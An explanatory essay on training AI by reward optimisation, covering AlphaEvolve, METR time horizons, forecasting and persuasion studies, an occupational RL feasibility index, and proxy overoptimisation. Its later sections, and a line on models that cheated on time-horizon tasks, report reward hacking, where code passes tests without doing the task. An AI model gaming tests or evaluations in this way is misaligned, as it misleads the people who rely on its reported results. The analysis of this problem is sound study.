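Many engineering problems have no single right answer but offer a graded reward, such as running time or energy use. AlphaEvolve, a Google system, searches for computer programs that score well on such a reward. As *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains, it keeps a population of programs, and a language model alters some of the better ones to make new candidates. An evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores each candidate. Only correct, highly ranked programs return to the population, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize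 Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which describes a later use of the system on code for computing with encrypted data. The system also preserves some variety in the population, because a search that keeps only the best program so far can get stuck. This search improves the programs without changing the language model's weights.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025), which introduced the system, reports improvements on some well-studied problems. In Wei's example of packing eleven unit hexagons into a larger one, the system reduced the side of the outer hexagon from 3.943 to 3.931. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. The human baseline in these cases is the best published result, which is harder to beat when more people have worked on the problem.

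AlphaEvolve's best-known industrial result is a short rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Capacity is wasted when a machine runs out of memory while its processors still have room, or the reverse. AlphaEvolve searched for the rule using a simulator built from past workloads to score candidates. Novikov and colleagues report that the rule, once in use, recovered on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Google preferred it to a policy trained by deep RL because it performed better and engineers could read and debug it. When a compact rule is enough, searching for one can therefore be better than training a network.

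The approach can work without Google's models. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. But people still have to build the evaluator, and that can be slow. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematical work with AlphaEvolve, experts spent many months working out the constraints and rewards that would lead it to valid solutions. They often learned what they had failed to specify only by looking at early results.

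#### Cooling buildings

Industrial control is harder because the system acts on equipment that nobody can reset. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) describes trials by DeepMind and Google at two real facilities. The policy chose settings for the cooling plant and was rewarded for using less energy while keeping the plant within operating limits. It could not experiment freely, so the researchers trained it partly on records of the plant's past operation. It used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other than the existing controls, which followed rules written by engineers.

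In this case the engineers trained the system on the outcome they cared about, and the comparison was with professional practice in a working plant. The savings are modest compared with the gains in mathematics, perhaps because physical limits leave little energy to save. Two sites are too few to show how well the method would work in other buildings.

#### Speeding up AI research code

Anthropic has a standard test in which a model must speed up code that trains a small language model. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times to 52 times within a year. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. A program can check that the code still trains the small model properly and then time it.

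The human figure is the time an expert needs to reach a modest target, not a measure of how far the same person would get in a month, so it doesn't show that the newer model is 13 times as good as an expert. Anthropic also reports the task as an evaluation, so a high score doesn't establish that the model trained on this exact problem, though it does suggest that skill at optimising code carries over to a program of this kind. The automated researchers that Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues described in August 2026 also worked towards scored targets, so their work left out deciding what to aim for, which is part of research.

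### How long a task can be

These tests say little about how much work a system can do in one go. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures this with a "time horizon". It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then runs a model on the same tasks many times. Success usually becomes rarer as the human time increases, and METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form,

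P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

where t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the model's horizon, and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. For 80% reliability, (t ÷ h)^β must equal ¼, so if β is 1, the tasks can be only a quarter as long.

A model with a four-hour horizon may finish its work in minutes, or fail at a different task that a person finds easy. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 214 minutes, although a later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. GPT-4, from 2023, had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes. By May 2026, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that METR's tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. Some other figures are disputed because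 models cheated.

METR scores the tasks automatically, so the horizon describes work that someone has already given a clear goal and a check, much like the tasks companies train these models on. The horizon has increased by a very large amount for that kind of work. But a day-long office assignment may involve colleagues, unstated preferences and requirements that change during the day, and the horizon doesn't predict how well a model would handle them.

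### Countable outcomes of judgement

Some work that seems to depend on judgement still has an outcome that anyone can check. A political forecaster weighs polls, personalities and precedent in ways that are hard to explain, but the forecast can eventually be compared with the election result.

A common way to score a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the true chance of the event is q, the expected score is

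(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second part is luck, which no forecaster can remove. The first part is smallest when p equals q, so forecasters do best by stating the true chance. A forecaster who thinks the chance of rain is 70% gains nothing by announcing 100%. The score therefore rewards good judgement about uncertainty without anyone having to define good judgement.

Waiting for events to resolve would make training slow, but developers can use questions whose answers are already known, provided that the model sees only information from before the event. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way on prediction-market questions. It matched or exceeded the accuracy of OpenAI's much larger o1, and its probabilities were much closer to how often events happened. In a trading simulation, its bets returned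 more than 10%. This is direct evidence that RL can improve forecasting, though a simulated profit is a weaker test than a contest against skilled people.

Metaculus, a forecasting site, runs such contests in its seasonal cups. A system from the British start-up Mantic finished eighth in the summer of 2025, and an AI has since won one of the cups. A win doesn't by itself show that RL was responsible, because developers can also build a strong forecaster from a general model that searches the news and averages many estimates. Metaculus also scores each forecast over the life of the question, which favours a program that can update every answer daily over people who don't have the time. Each cup has a limited number of questions, so a single win also involves some luck.

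Persuasion can also be measured by how much money people donate or how far they move on a scale of agreement. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. These are demanding human baselines, but the comparison alone can't show that training on persuasion produced the advantage, because a general chatbot already has a vast supply of facts and can answer any objection at once.

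In an earlier study by the same group, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked with language models about political issues. Extra training for persuasion made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more so. In one version, a reward model scored several possible replies by how persuasive each was likely to be, and the system sent the reply with the highest score. Optimising for persuasion therefore works, at least in short conversations with paid volunteers. The study measured persuasion by how much people's opinions changed, whether or not the new opinions were better founded.

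### Why the record favours scored tasks

In all these cases, people defined success before the system began, by choosing the theorem to prove, the energy use to reduce or the question to forecast. The system then found a better way to reach that target. The evidence that training on the outcome caused the success is clearest for games, DeepSeek-R1, the cooling trials and the small forecasting model. AlphaEvolve searched without training. For the newest mathematical models and the winning forecaster, there is stronger evidence of the result than of what caused it.

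Like the popular benchmarks, these cases are a biased sample, because a good way to score a task makes it easier both to train a system and to prove that it has beaten an expert. If a model became as good as the best editors in publishing, no leaderboard would show it, and editors would argue about whether it was true. Tasks without scores may also lag partly because companies have put less effort into them. One founder of a company that builds training environments told Barber and Denain that AI laboratories put great weight on "what's valuable and what is quantifiable".

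Comparing tasks within one training program avoids some of this bias, since the developer, base model and method stay the same. Guo and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 made large gains in mathematics and contest programming but did not greatly improve on its predecessor in software engineering. They attribute this to slow evaluation, which had kept them from applying RL to software tasks on a large scale. Tests could already show whether a solution worked. Later models, trained with better infrastructure, have improved greatly on the same kind of work, so the obstacle in this case was slow evaluation, not a limit on what RL could learn.

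## Which occupations have tasks that could be trained this way?

To estimate how much ordinary work might suit training by reward optimisation, researchers usually start from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in each occupation. They rate each task, then average the ratings for each occupation. The average measures exposure, meaning how far a technology could affect the occupation's tasks. It doesn't predict how many people will lose their jobs.

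### Earlier measures of exposure

Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018), in *What Can Machines Learn and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, rated 18,156 O*NET tasks for "suitability for machine learning". At least one of their criteria fits imitation better than reward. According to a research brief from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy (2018), a task's inputs and outputs had to be measurable enough for a machine to learn how one leads to the other. Most occupations contained some suitable tasks, but machine learning could take over very few occupations completely.

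In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) introduced a new measure for language models, based on whether one would at least halve the time a worker needs for a task without lowering the quality. People and GPT-4 labelled the tasks separately. In the most widely used version, known as β, a task scores 1 if a chatbot alone would save that much time, 0.5 if the chatbot would need extra software built around it to do so, and 0 otherwise.

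These scores are still the usual reference point, but *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) points out that they describe what a language model of early 2023 could feasibly speed up. Saving a worker's time is also different from learning to do the work. A chief executive may draft letters twice as fast with a chatbot, but that is no reason to think anyone could train a system to run the company.

### How the RL Feasibility Index works

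*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) tries to measure learnability directly. Its RL Feasibility Index covers 17,951 tasks in 894 American occupations. A language model rates how feasible it would be to build an environment in which an already capable model could learn each task through RL. The rating model receives the task description, the occupation's title and a long rubric. The occupation's title matters because a statistical assistant who "prepares reports" formats tables, while a chief sustainability officer weighs conflicting evidence. The researchers published the index in May 2026 and later revised it with a newer rating model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which changed some of the results considerably.

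The rating model first checks whether a task requires a body. If it does, as with laying bricks, the task scores zero and is not rated further, because the index covers only training in software, not robots. In the revised version, 43.9% of scored tasks fail this physical gate. The model rates every other task from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions, where 10 is most favourable to RL.

The table shows ratings on the eight dimensions for one of a payroll clerk's tasks, calculating wages and deductions from timesheets. The ratings are invented to show the arithmetic.

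| Dimension | What earns a high rating | Payroll calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | A program can check the result exactly | 9 |
| Simulability | The setting is digital and cheap to copy | 9 |
| Observability | The relevant information is available in structured digital form | 8 |
| Task variability | One case looks much like the next | 6 |
| Decision depth | The task takes one step, not a long chain of decisions | 8 |
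| Feedback | Signals about performance are frequent and specific | 8 |
| Tool access | The system can work through code or text instead of clicking through screens | 7 |
| Output tangibility | A grader can judge the finished product on its own | 9 |

The ratings add up to 64, so their mean is 8. The index then stretches the scale of 1 to 10 so that it runs from 0 to 100:

score = (mean rating − 1) ÷ 9 × 100 = (8 − 1) ÷ 9 × 100 = 77.8

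An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by O*NET's importance ratings. Suppose the clerk had only one other task, handing out paper payslips, which fails the gate and so scores 0. If the calculation has an importance of 4.5 and handing out payslips has an importance of 3, the occupation scores (4.5 × 77.8 + 3 × 0) ÷ 7.5, or 46.7. Physical duties therefore lower an occupation's score a great deal, even when its other tasks are easy to train.

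The dimensions overlap with the properties that Wei and Karpathy listed, but none of them covers whether a system already succeeds sometimes. Instead, the prompt tells the rating model to assume that the starting model is highly capable, and to allow for methods that could plausibly arrive within five years, including better AI graders. The scores therefore include a forecast of how well developers will learn to score subjective work.

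### Which occupations score highest

Data entry keyers score highest, at 76.1, followed by proofreaders, payroll clerks and order clerks. Travel agents, tax preparers and insurance claims clerks are also in the top ten. People in these jobs work almost entirely on computers, mostly follow rules, and produce results that someone can check. Forty-seven occupations, including dishwashers, stonemasons and housekeeping cleaners, score zero because all their tasks fail the gate.

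Among broad groups, computer and mathematical occupations have the highest mean, 56.1. Office and administrative support follows with 53.2, and business and financial occupations with 50.4. Construction has the lowest at 7.6.

Among the tasks that pass the gate, task variability and verification have the lowest mean ratings, at 4.4 and 5.2 out of 10. Output tangibility and tool access have the highest. Most digital work produces a document or file that a grader could open, but the work varies from case to case, and it is harder to judge whether the output is good.

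Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink also matched the scores to 94.5 million American job positions from Revelio Labs, a company that compiles data from public professional profiles. Mean exposure rises from 34.2 in the lowest tenth of earners to a peak of 42.7 in the eighth, then falls to 39.0 in the highest. It also rises with seniority, from 37.0 at entry level to 42.9 in mid-level positions, before falling to 34.2 among executives. Earlier waves of automation also affected the middle of the labour market most.

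The pattern by pay is weaker than the pattern by seniority. After accounting for seniority, the researchers found no clear link between an occupation's score and its average salary. The data probably contain too few physical jobs, because a dishwasher is less likely than an accountant to keep a professional profile. This would make the lowest-paid tenth look more exposed than it is. The seniority pattern holds within broad occupational groups, but every position receives the score of its whole occupation. The curve therefore reflects which occupations senior people tend to have, and can't show whether a senior accountant's tasks are harder to train than a junior's.

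### Plant operators rise and chief executives fall

The RL index and β differ most for two kinds of work. Power plant operators watch instruments, compare the readings with set limits and adjust the controls. They write little, so a chatbot would save them little time, and their β is low. But they have a limited number of possible actions, the instruments respond at once, and engineers can simulate the plant. They therefore score much higher on the RL index, as do railroad conductors and supervisors of aircraft cargo handling.

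Chief executives and musicians fall instead. A language model can help with much of what they write or plan, but songs, like novels, are hard to score, and corporate decisions are hard to replay. Microbiologists also fall, perhaps partly because of the gate, since laboratory work involves physical tasks.

These examples are exceptions, as the two measures have a correlation of 0.91 across all tasks. Splitting occupations at the median of each measure puts 792 of 888 in the same half on both, and these account for 91% of the positions in the Revelio data from October 2022. The 48 occupations that score low on β and high on RL feasibility hold only 3.3% of positions, with an average salary of about $76,000. The 48 that score high on β and low on RL feasibility hold 5.4%, with an average salary of about $123,000, and 44% of their positions are managerial or higher.

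Much of the agreement between the two measures comes from physical work, which scores at or near zero on both. When Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink removed the tasks that failed the gate and recalculated both measures, the correlation fell to 0.38. The measures therefore give largely similar results for which jobs software cannot do, but much less similar results for how the remaining work compares.

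The figure of 0.38 needs to be read with some care. In the May version, the researchers noted that stone cutters and glass installers have only one or two administrative tasks left after the removal. Scores based on so few tasks are erratic, and giving these occupations the same weight as one with twenty digital tasks would by itself lower the correlation.

The correlation also depends on who labelled the tasks for β. It is 0.38 with GPT-4's labels but −0.10, or practically nothing, with human labels. Some of the agreement that remains after the removal may therefore reflect habits that language models share when they rate work. The gap between the two correlations may also reflect human error. For example, human annotators gave medical transcriptionists an exposure of 0.23, while GPT-4 gave them 0.87, and it isn't obvious that the human rating is right.

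Policymakers might most want a list of the occupations that earlier measures overlooked, but that list depends heavily on whether physical tasks are counted. With physical tasks removed, 150 occupations score low on β and high on RL feasibility. Only 17 of them were in that category when all tasks were counted. The case for worrying about plant operators and conductors therefore depends on an unstable list.

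### When one weakness should be fatal

A task that nobody can reliably verify can still receive an excellent score. Suppose a task is rated 1, the lowest possible rating, for verification and 9 for everything else. Its ratings add up to 64, which gives a score of 77.8, the same as the payroll calculation and higher than the average of any occupation in the index. Under the rubric, a verification rating of 1 means that only rare experts can judge the work, that they disagree about it, and that it leaves nothing to inspect, so a developer would have no dependable reward to train on.

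This happens because all eight dimensions have equal weight, so each can change a score by at most 12.5 points. In the May version, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink defended equal weights by arguing that a perfectly verifiable task that nobody can simulate is no better suited to RL than a perfectly simulable task that nobody can verify. That seems right, but it is an argument against averaging, which lets good ratings on other dimensions make up for either failure. The same appendix also describes simulability as a prerequisite, even though it has only an eighth of the weight.

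Using the lowest of the eight ratings as the score would give the example zero, but would be too strict in general, because a task with highly varied cases may only need more training data. A geometric mean, which penalises uneven ratings, would still give the example 64.9. A better method would probably be to treat verification and simulability as gates, as the index already does with physical work, and average the other six ratings.

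Tasks this lopsided are probably rare. Work that leaves nothing to inspect is unlikely to score 9 for output tangibility, and the ratings tend to rise and fall together. In the revised version, a single underlying factor accounts for 69% of their variation. Averaging may therefore have little effect on the overall ranking. But the errors will be largest for tasks that are easy in most respects and impossible in one, and a reliable index would be especially useful for those tasks.

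Counsellors score above the median, even though the rubric gives the outcomes of psychotherapy as an example of contested professional judgement. The median is only 28.9 because so many occupations include physical tasks, which count as zero. An occupation with no physical tasks would exceed it with an average rating of just over 3.6 out of 10. An occupation can therefore rank in the upper half mainly because people do the work by talking or typing.

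### Agreement between raters

The index depends on a language model's rating of each task, and such ratings can vary widely. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, had three leading models apply the rubric of Eloundou and colleagues to identical tasks. Mean exposure ranged from 0.14 with one model to 0.51 with another, and agreement on the labels was as low as 57%. The choice of model also changed a labour-market estimate for American counties from significantly negative to positive but insignificant. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* quotes the researchers calling the approach "circular", because the technology under study is also the measuring instrument.

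To check their own index for this problem, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink rescored every task with two other models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3. The new occupation scores correlated at about 0.97 with the originals. The averages were also close, at 29.0 for Gemini, 29.3 for GPT and 33.1 for GLM. Part of this agreement comes from the gate, since any raters who put stonemasons at zero and payroll clerks near the top will correlate strongly. Even so, the index looks much more stable than the scores that Yin and colleagues examined.

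Stable ratings can still be wrong. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, who used nine models to rate British jobs, break a rating down roughly as follows:

rating = true exposure + error common to all raters + error of this rater + noise

Comparing or averaging several models can reveal and reduce the last two terms, but the common error stays the same however many models are used. Language models are trained on overlapping text, so if that text makes control rooms sound more orderly than they are, all the models may overestimate how easily a system could learn to run one.

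*The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), a study of Chinese job advertisements, tests separately whether its ratings agree with each other and whether they match outside measures. The ratings from fourteen models agreed so closely that their combined reliability was between 0.95 and 0.99 on every dimension. The combined ratings also had a correlation of 0.79 with an older index of AI exposure. This comparison is a better check than agreement between models, but the older index is also an estimate of exposure, not a record of what AI has done.

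Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, want exposure measures to rest on evidence instead of a model's unaided estimates. Logs of what people ask AI systems to do are one source, but Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, found that these logs also reflect who uses each platform. Switching platforms changed their estimate of AI's effect on employment by a factor of 1.9, and consumer and business logs from the same company gave effects in opposite directions. Logs have another drawback for measuring RL feasibility, because people mostly use AI for things it can already do, while the index is meant to identify what it could learn.

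A direct test would be to pick tasks with high, medium and low scores, spend the same amount on building an environment for each, train one model on all of them, and check whether the model improved most where the index predicted. This would be expensive, but AI companies that have built environments for many kinds of office work may already have the data for a rough version.

### What changed after May

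The two versions of the index use the same formula, but many of their results differ.

| | May 2026 version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Rating model | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Tasks that fail the physical gate | 40.7% | 43.9% |
| Mean occupation score | 26.9 | 29.0 |
| Highest occupation score | 71.0 | 76.1 |
| Lowest-rated dimensions | Task variability (3.7), decision depth (4.4) | Task variability (4.4), verification (5.2) |
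| Correlation with β, all tasks | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Correlation with β, digital tasks only | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Link with salary, allowing for seniority (2022 positions) | Positive | No clear link |
| Job openings | Relative fall in more exposed occupations | Not included |

Clerical and computing work still scores high, construction still scores low, and exposure still peaks in mid-career. The finer findings changed most. In May, the index seemed to measure something almost unrelated to β within digital work, and better-paid occupations seemed more exposed than others at the same seniority. The rating model may not account for all of these changes, because the versions also differ in other ways. Still, three models from the same period can agree at 0.97 while an older one leads to different conclusions. Henseke and colleagues found something similar in their British ratings, where switching between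 generations of one company's models changed the results as much as switching between companies.

#### Job openings

The May version also contained the only direct evidence that RL exposure was affecting hiring. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink tracked job openings in 867 occupations over 51 months. Within each broad occupational group, they tested whether openings fell further after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, in occupations with higher RL scores. They reported that openings in more exposed occupations were starting to decline relative to the others in recent months. *Artificial intelligence is changing...and so are assumptions about its impact on jobs* (2026), a news item from King's College London, where Klein Teeselink teaches, publicised the finding and suggested that the labour market might already be shifting. The revised version omits the analysis.

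Even if the decline was real, RL may not have caused it. The two measures had a correlation of 0.88, so most occupations that suit RL were also ones in which chatbots save time, and employers might have cut hiring because of that time saving instead. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) found larger declines in job-finding and job-switching rates among American workers with high AI exposure and adoption. It measured exposure to AI in general, so its results can't separate the two explanations either.

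Remote work is another possible explanation. Henseke and colleagues compared British job vacancies before and after ChatGPT's release. With all nine of their rating models, they found that vacancies had shifted away from the more exposed occupations. But when they allowed vacancies for jobs that people can do from home to follow a separate trend, seven of the nine estimates became significantly positive, and the combined estimate was indistinguishable from zero. The RL index could easily have the same problem, because its gate gives zero to physical tasks, and people can't do most of those from home.

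Comparing the occupations on which the two measures disagree would be more informative. If RL were reducing hiring, openings should fall for plant operators and railroad conductors, whose work suits RL but gains little from a chatbot and mostly can't be done at home. Openings should fall less for chief executives and musicians. But the first group accounts for only about 3% of positions, and a change in energy policy or rail regulation could easily hide the effect.

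## What goes wrong when the reward leaves out part of the job?

Payroll clerks rank near the top of the RL Feasibility Index partly because a program can check their calculations exactly. But a good clerk also notices when a timesheet looks wrong and asks someone about it, and a reward for correct totals gives no credit for asking. Economists studied this problem in human pay long before language models existed, and found that a strong reward for the measurable part of a job can make the job as a whole go worse.

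### Paying for the measurable part

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a dispute about paying American teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

In a simple version of the economists' model, a worker divides effort between two tasks, and the employer can measure only one of them. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a rate, α, for each unit of measured output. If the measure is exact, or the worker doesn't mind risk, the best rate is

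α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured task and the unmeasured task, respectively. The C terms describe how quickly effort becomes tiring, and their ratio is the amount of unmeasured effort that one more unit of measured effort displaces. The best rate is therefore the value of the extra measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces.

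Suppose an extra hour of test practice is worth $10 and an hour of creative work is worth $15. If each hour of practice displaces 0.6 hours of creative work, the school should pay 10 − 15 × 0.6 = $1 for it, a tenth of what the practice is worth by itself. If it displaces 0.8 hours, the formula gives −$2. But a negative rate would encourage teachers to lower scores on purpose, which takes no effort, so the school should pay a fixed salary instead. If practice makes creative work easier to teach, the number of hours displaced is negative and the best rate rises above $10.

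House renovation is a more extreme case. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the builder will do a certain amount of work for a fixed price and doesn't mind how it is divided between the measured and unmeasured parts of the job, and that the result is worthless if the unmeasured part is neglected entirely. Any bonus for speed then leads the builder to put all their effort into speed, so the best contract has no bonus. This could explain why fixed pay is common even where good measures exist, but the explanation depends on workers doing some useful work without extra pay.

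Pay in the fast-food industry fits the theory. Owners of franchised restaurants pay at most 10% of sales in royalties and keep the rest, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no bonus for sales or profit. An owner who neglects the restaurant's reputation loses money later, whereas a manager with a large sales bonus could neglect it, collect the bonus and leave.

In the model, employers also do better by putting the easily measured tasks in one job, with strong incentives, and the others in another job, with weak ones. For automation, this suggests training a system on the measurable tasks and leaving the others to people. That requires the tasks to be separable, and operating a machine and taking care of it often aren't.

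*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the economists' model to AI. The comparison is imperfect because a network doesn't get tired, so work on one criterion need not take effort away from another. The criteria can still conflict in the product, for instance when the quickest way to pass a test is to add a special case that makes the code harder to maintain. During RL, a network's only equivalent of the builder's willingness to do unrewarded work is the habits it acquired in pretraining and imitation, which RL can wear away. Training for fewer steps, or with a larger penalty for moving away from the reference copy, preserves more of these habits and is probably the nearest equivalent to a fixed wage.

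### Why rewards have gaps

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that reward designers can't measure everything that matters, for much the same reasons that nobody can write a complete contract. When a seller agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, both sides assume, without writing it down, that the seller needn't deliver if a hurricane destroys the crop and that the buyer needn't pay for rotten peas. Nobody can think of every such case, and writing down even the foreseeable ones is expensive. A court also can't enforce a clause about something it can't verify. Reward designers face similar limits, and they leave some gaps on purpose because they expect to know more later.

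Incomplete human contracts still work because people fill the gaps with shared expectations. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker who is paid for each box moved across a room. If a vase is in the way, the worker walks around it, though the contract doesn't mention vases, because breaking it could mean a bill, a bad reputation or embarrassment. A robot with the same reward would knock the vase over. Adding a penalty for broken vases wouldn't be enough, because breaking one might be justified if the boxes held medical equipment that trauma patients urgently needed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that an AI system needs some way to draw on the norms around it, as the worker does.

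They wrote this in 2018, before large language models were in wide use. A current model has read a great deal about vases and emergencies, and could probably work out when breaking a vase is acceptable. Lack of knowledge is therefore less of an obstacle now, but training can still cause the problem. If the reward counts only boxes, an attempt that breaks the vase and saves a few seconds scores at least as well as a careful one, so nothing in the reward makes careful attempts more common.

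Their advice on driving follows Holmstrom and Milgrom. A designer can reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but will find it hard to reward the car for helping traffic flow by making room for others. They suggest that the designer may have to weaken the reward for arriving quickly so that an unreliable reward for cooperation still has some effect.

### What happens to the omitted parts

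*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses mathematically what happens when a system keeps optimising an incomplete reward. In the paper's model, people value several attributes of the world, but the reward includes only some of them, and all the attributes compete for limited resources.

One of their examples is a social media feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four. Their squares can't add up to more than 100, a limit that represents users' attention and the space on the screen. Suppose the feed starts with the values in the top row below, no attribute can fall below zero, and the reward counts only advertising revenue and quality of engagement.

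| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 18 |
| Highest true value | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| More optimisation | 6 | 6 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| Highest reward | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimisation can help at first, because the feed has little revenue and can gain some with little loss of diversity or well-being. Each further point of reward then reduces them by more. By the end, the reward has more than doubled and the feed is worse than it was at the start.

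Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation process settles at some state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. They also prove that the true value eventually falls below any given level if moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or bad, and if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Under these conditions, this second result holds for every fixed reward that leaves something out, whatever algorithm does the optimising.

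The theorem applies to optimisation without limit and doesn't specify how soon the decline begins. Real training runs stop, perhaps while the true value is still rising. Omitted attributes may also be unharmed if they don't compete with the reward. For example, a check on payroll totals ignores the payslip's typeface, but getting the totals right doesn't make the typeface worse. The danger is greatest when the omitted part matters a lot and takes substantial resources to provide.

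### How far developers can push a proxy

A proxy is a measure used in place of the thing people want. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how performance on the true aim changes as a policy optimises a proxy harder. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they replaced human judgement with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model. They used it to label pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on those labels to serve as proxies. Finally, they optimised against each proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

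One method was best-of-n selection, in which a policy writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To measure how much pressure this applies, they used the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n. If d is its square root, the gold score followed

true reward = d(a − bd)

where a and b depend on the proxy. The first part, ad, is a steady gain. The second part, bd², is a loss that is small at first and eventually takes over. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the true reward is 0.9 at d = 1, peaks at 2.5 when d = 5, and returns to zero at d = 10. At that point the answers are no better than the original policy's, even though their proxy scores are much higher. This is overoptimisation.

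These coefficients are only an illustration. Reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion answers to each question. The largest test by Gao and colleagues used 60,000, or a d of about 3.2. They chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results at 60,000. The peak comes at a ÷ 2b, so a proxy with the same a and a larger b would reach it with far fewer answers.

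For RL, the best-fitting formula was d(a − b log d), with different coefficients. RL moved the policy much further from its starting point for the same improvement, so a given d means different amounts of pressure under the two methods. Penalising movement away from the starting policy didn't raise the gold score at a given distance. It had the same effect as stopping training earlier, although the researchers warned this might depend on their settings.

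The true reward can fall as the proxy score rises only if the proxy's errors get worse among the highest-scoring answers. For example, a reward model might learn that raters slightly prefer longer answers, and then give its highest scores to answers so padded that no rater would want them. Random error can't explain the decline. If the proxy were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing a higher proxy score would always raise the expected true reward, though by less than the increase in the proxy score. If the noise and the true reward had equal variance, half of that increase would be real.

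*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found similar overoptimisation curves in methods that train the policy on preferences without a separate reward model. The RL formula fitted these results with half the error of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much more data would help. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, smaller proxies, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The attainable gain grew roughly as

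√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Beyond a certain point, allowing the policy to move further brings nothing unless there are more comparisons, and the logarithm makes those a slow remedy. When data are the limit, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the gain by only about 41%. Their theory assumes that the choice of pairs to compare doesn't depend on what the ratings reveal. A company that keeps collecting ratings of its current policy's answers may do better.

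All three studies used an AI model in place of human judgement. The curves show convincingly that optimising one model's score can lower another's, but they can't show exactly where people would notice the decline.

### Code that passes its tests

Tests for code don't have to predict what anyone would prefer, so they avoid many of a reward model's errors. But they can still leave out a criterion, for example by checking what a program does but not whether anyone could maintain it. A faulty test may accept a wrong solution or reject a right one. The policy may also game the tests, earning the reward without doing the task.

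METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares test results with the decisions of people who maintain the code. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Nearly all the changes had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes written by people, which the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. To allow for this inconsistency, METR divided the models' approval rates by 0.68. After this adjustment, approval rates were still on average 24 percentage points below the test scores, and maintainers would still have rejected roughly half the changes that passed.

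The maintainers rejected some changes for poor style or for ignoring the project's standards, which the tests did not check. Other changes had failed to solve the problem or had broken unrelated code, faults the tests should have caught. METR had asked the maintainers not to object to missing tests, so the real standard would have been somewhat stricter.

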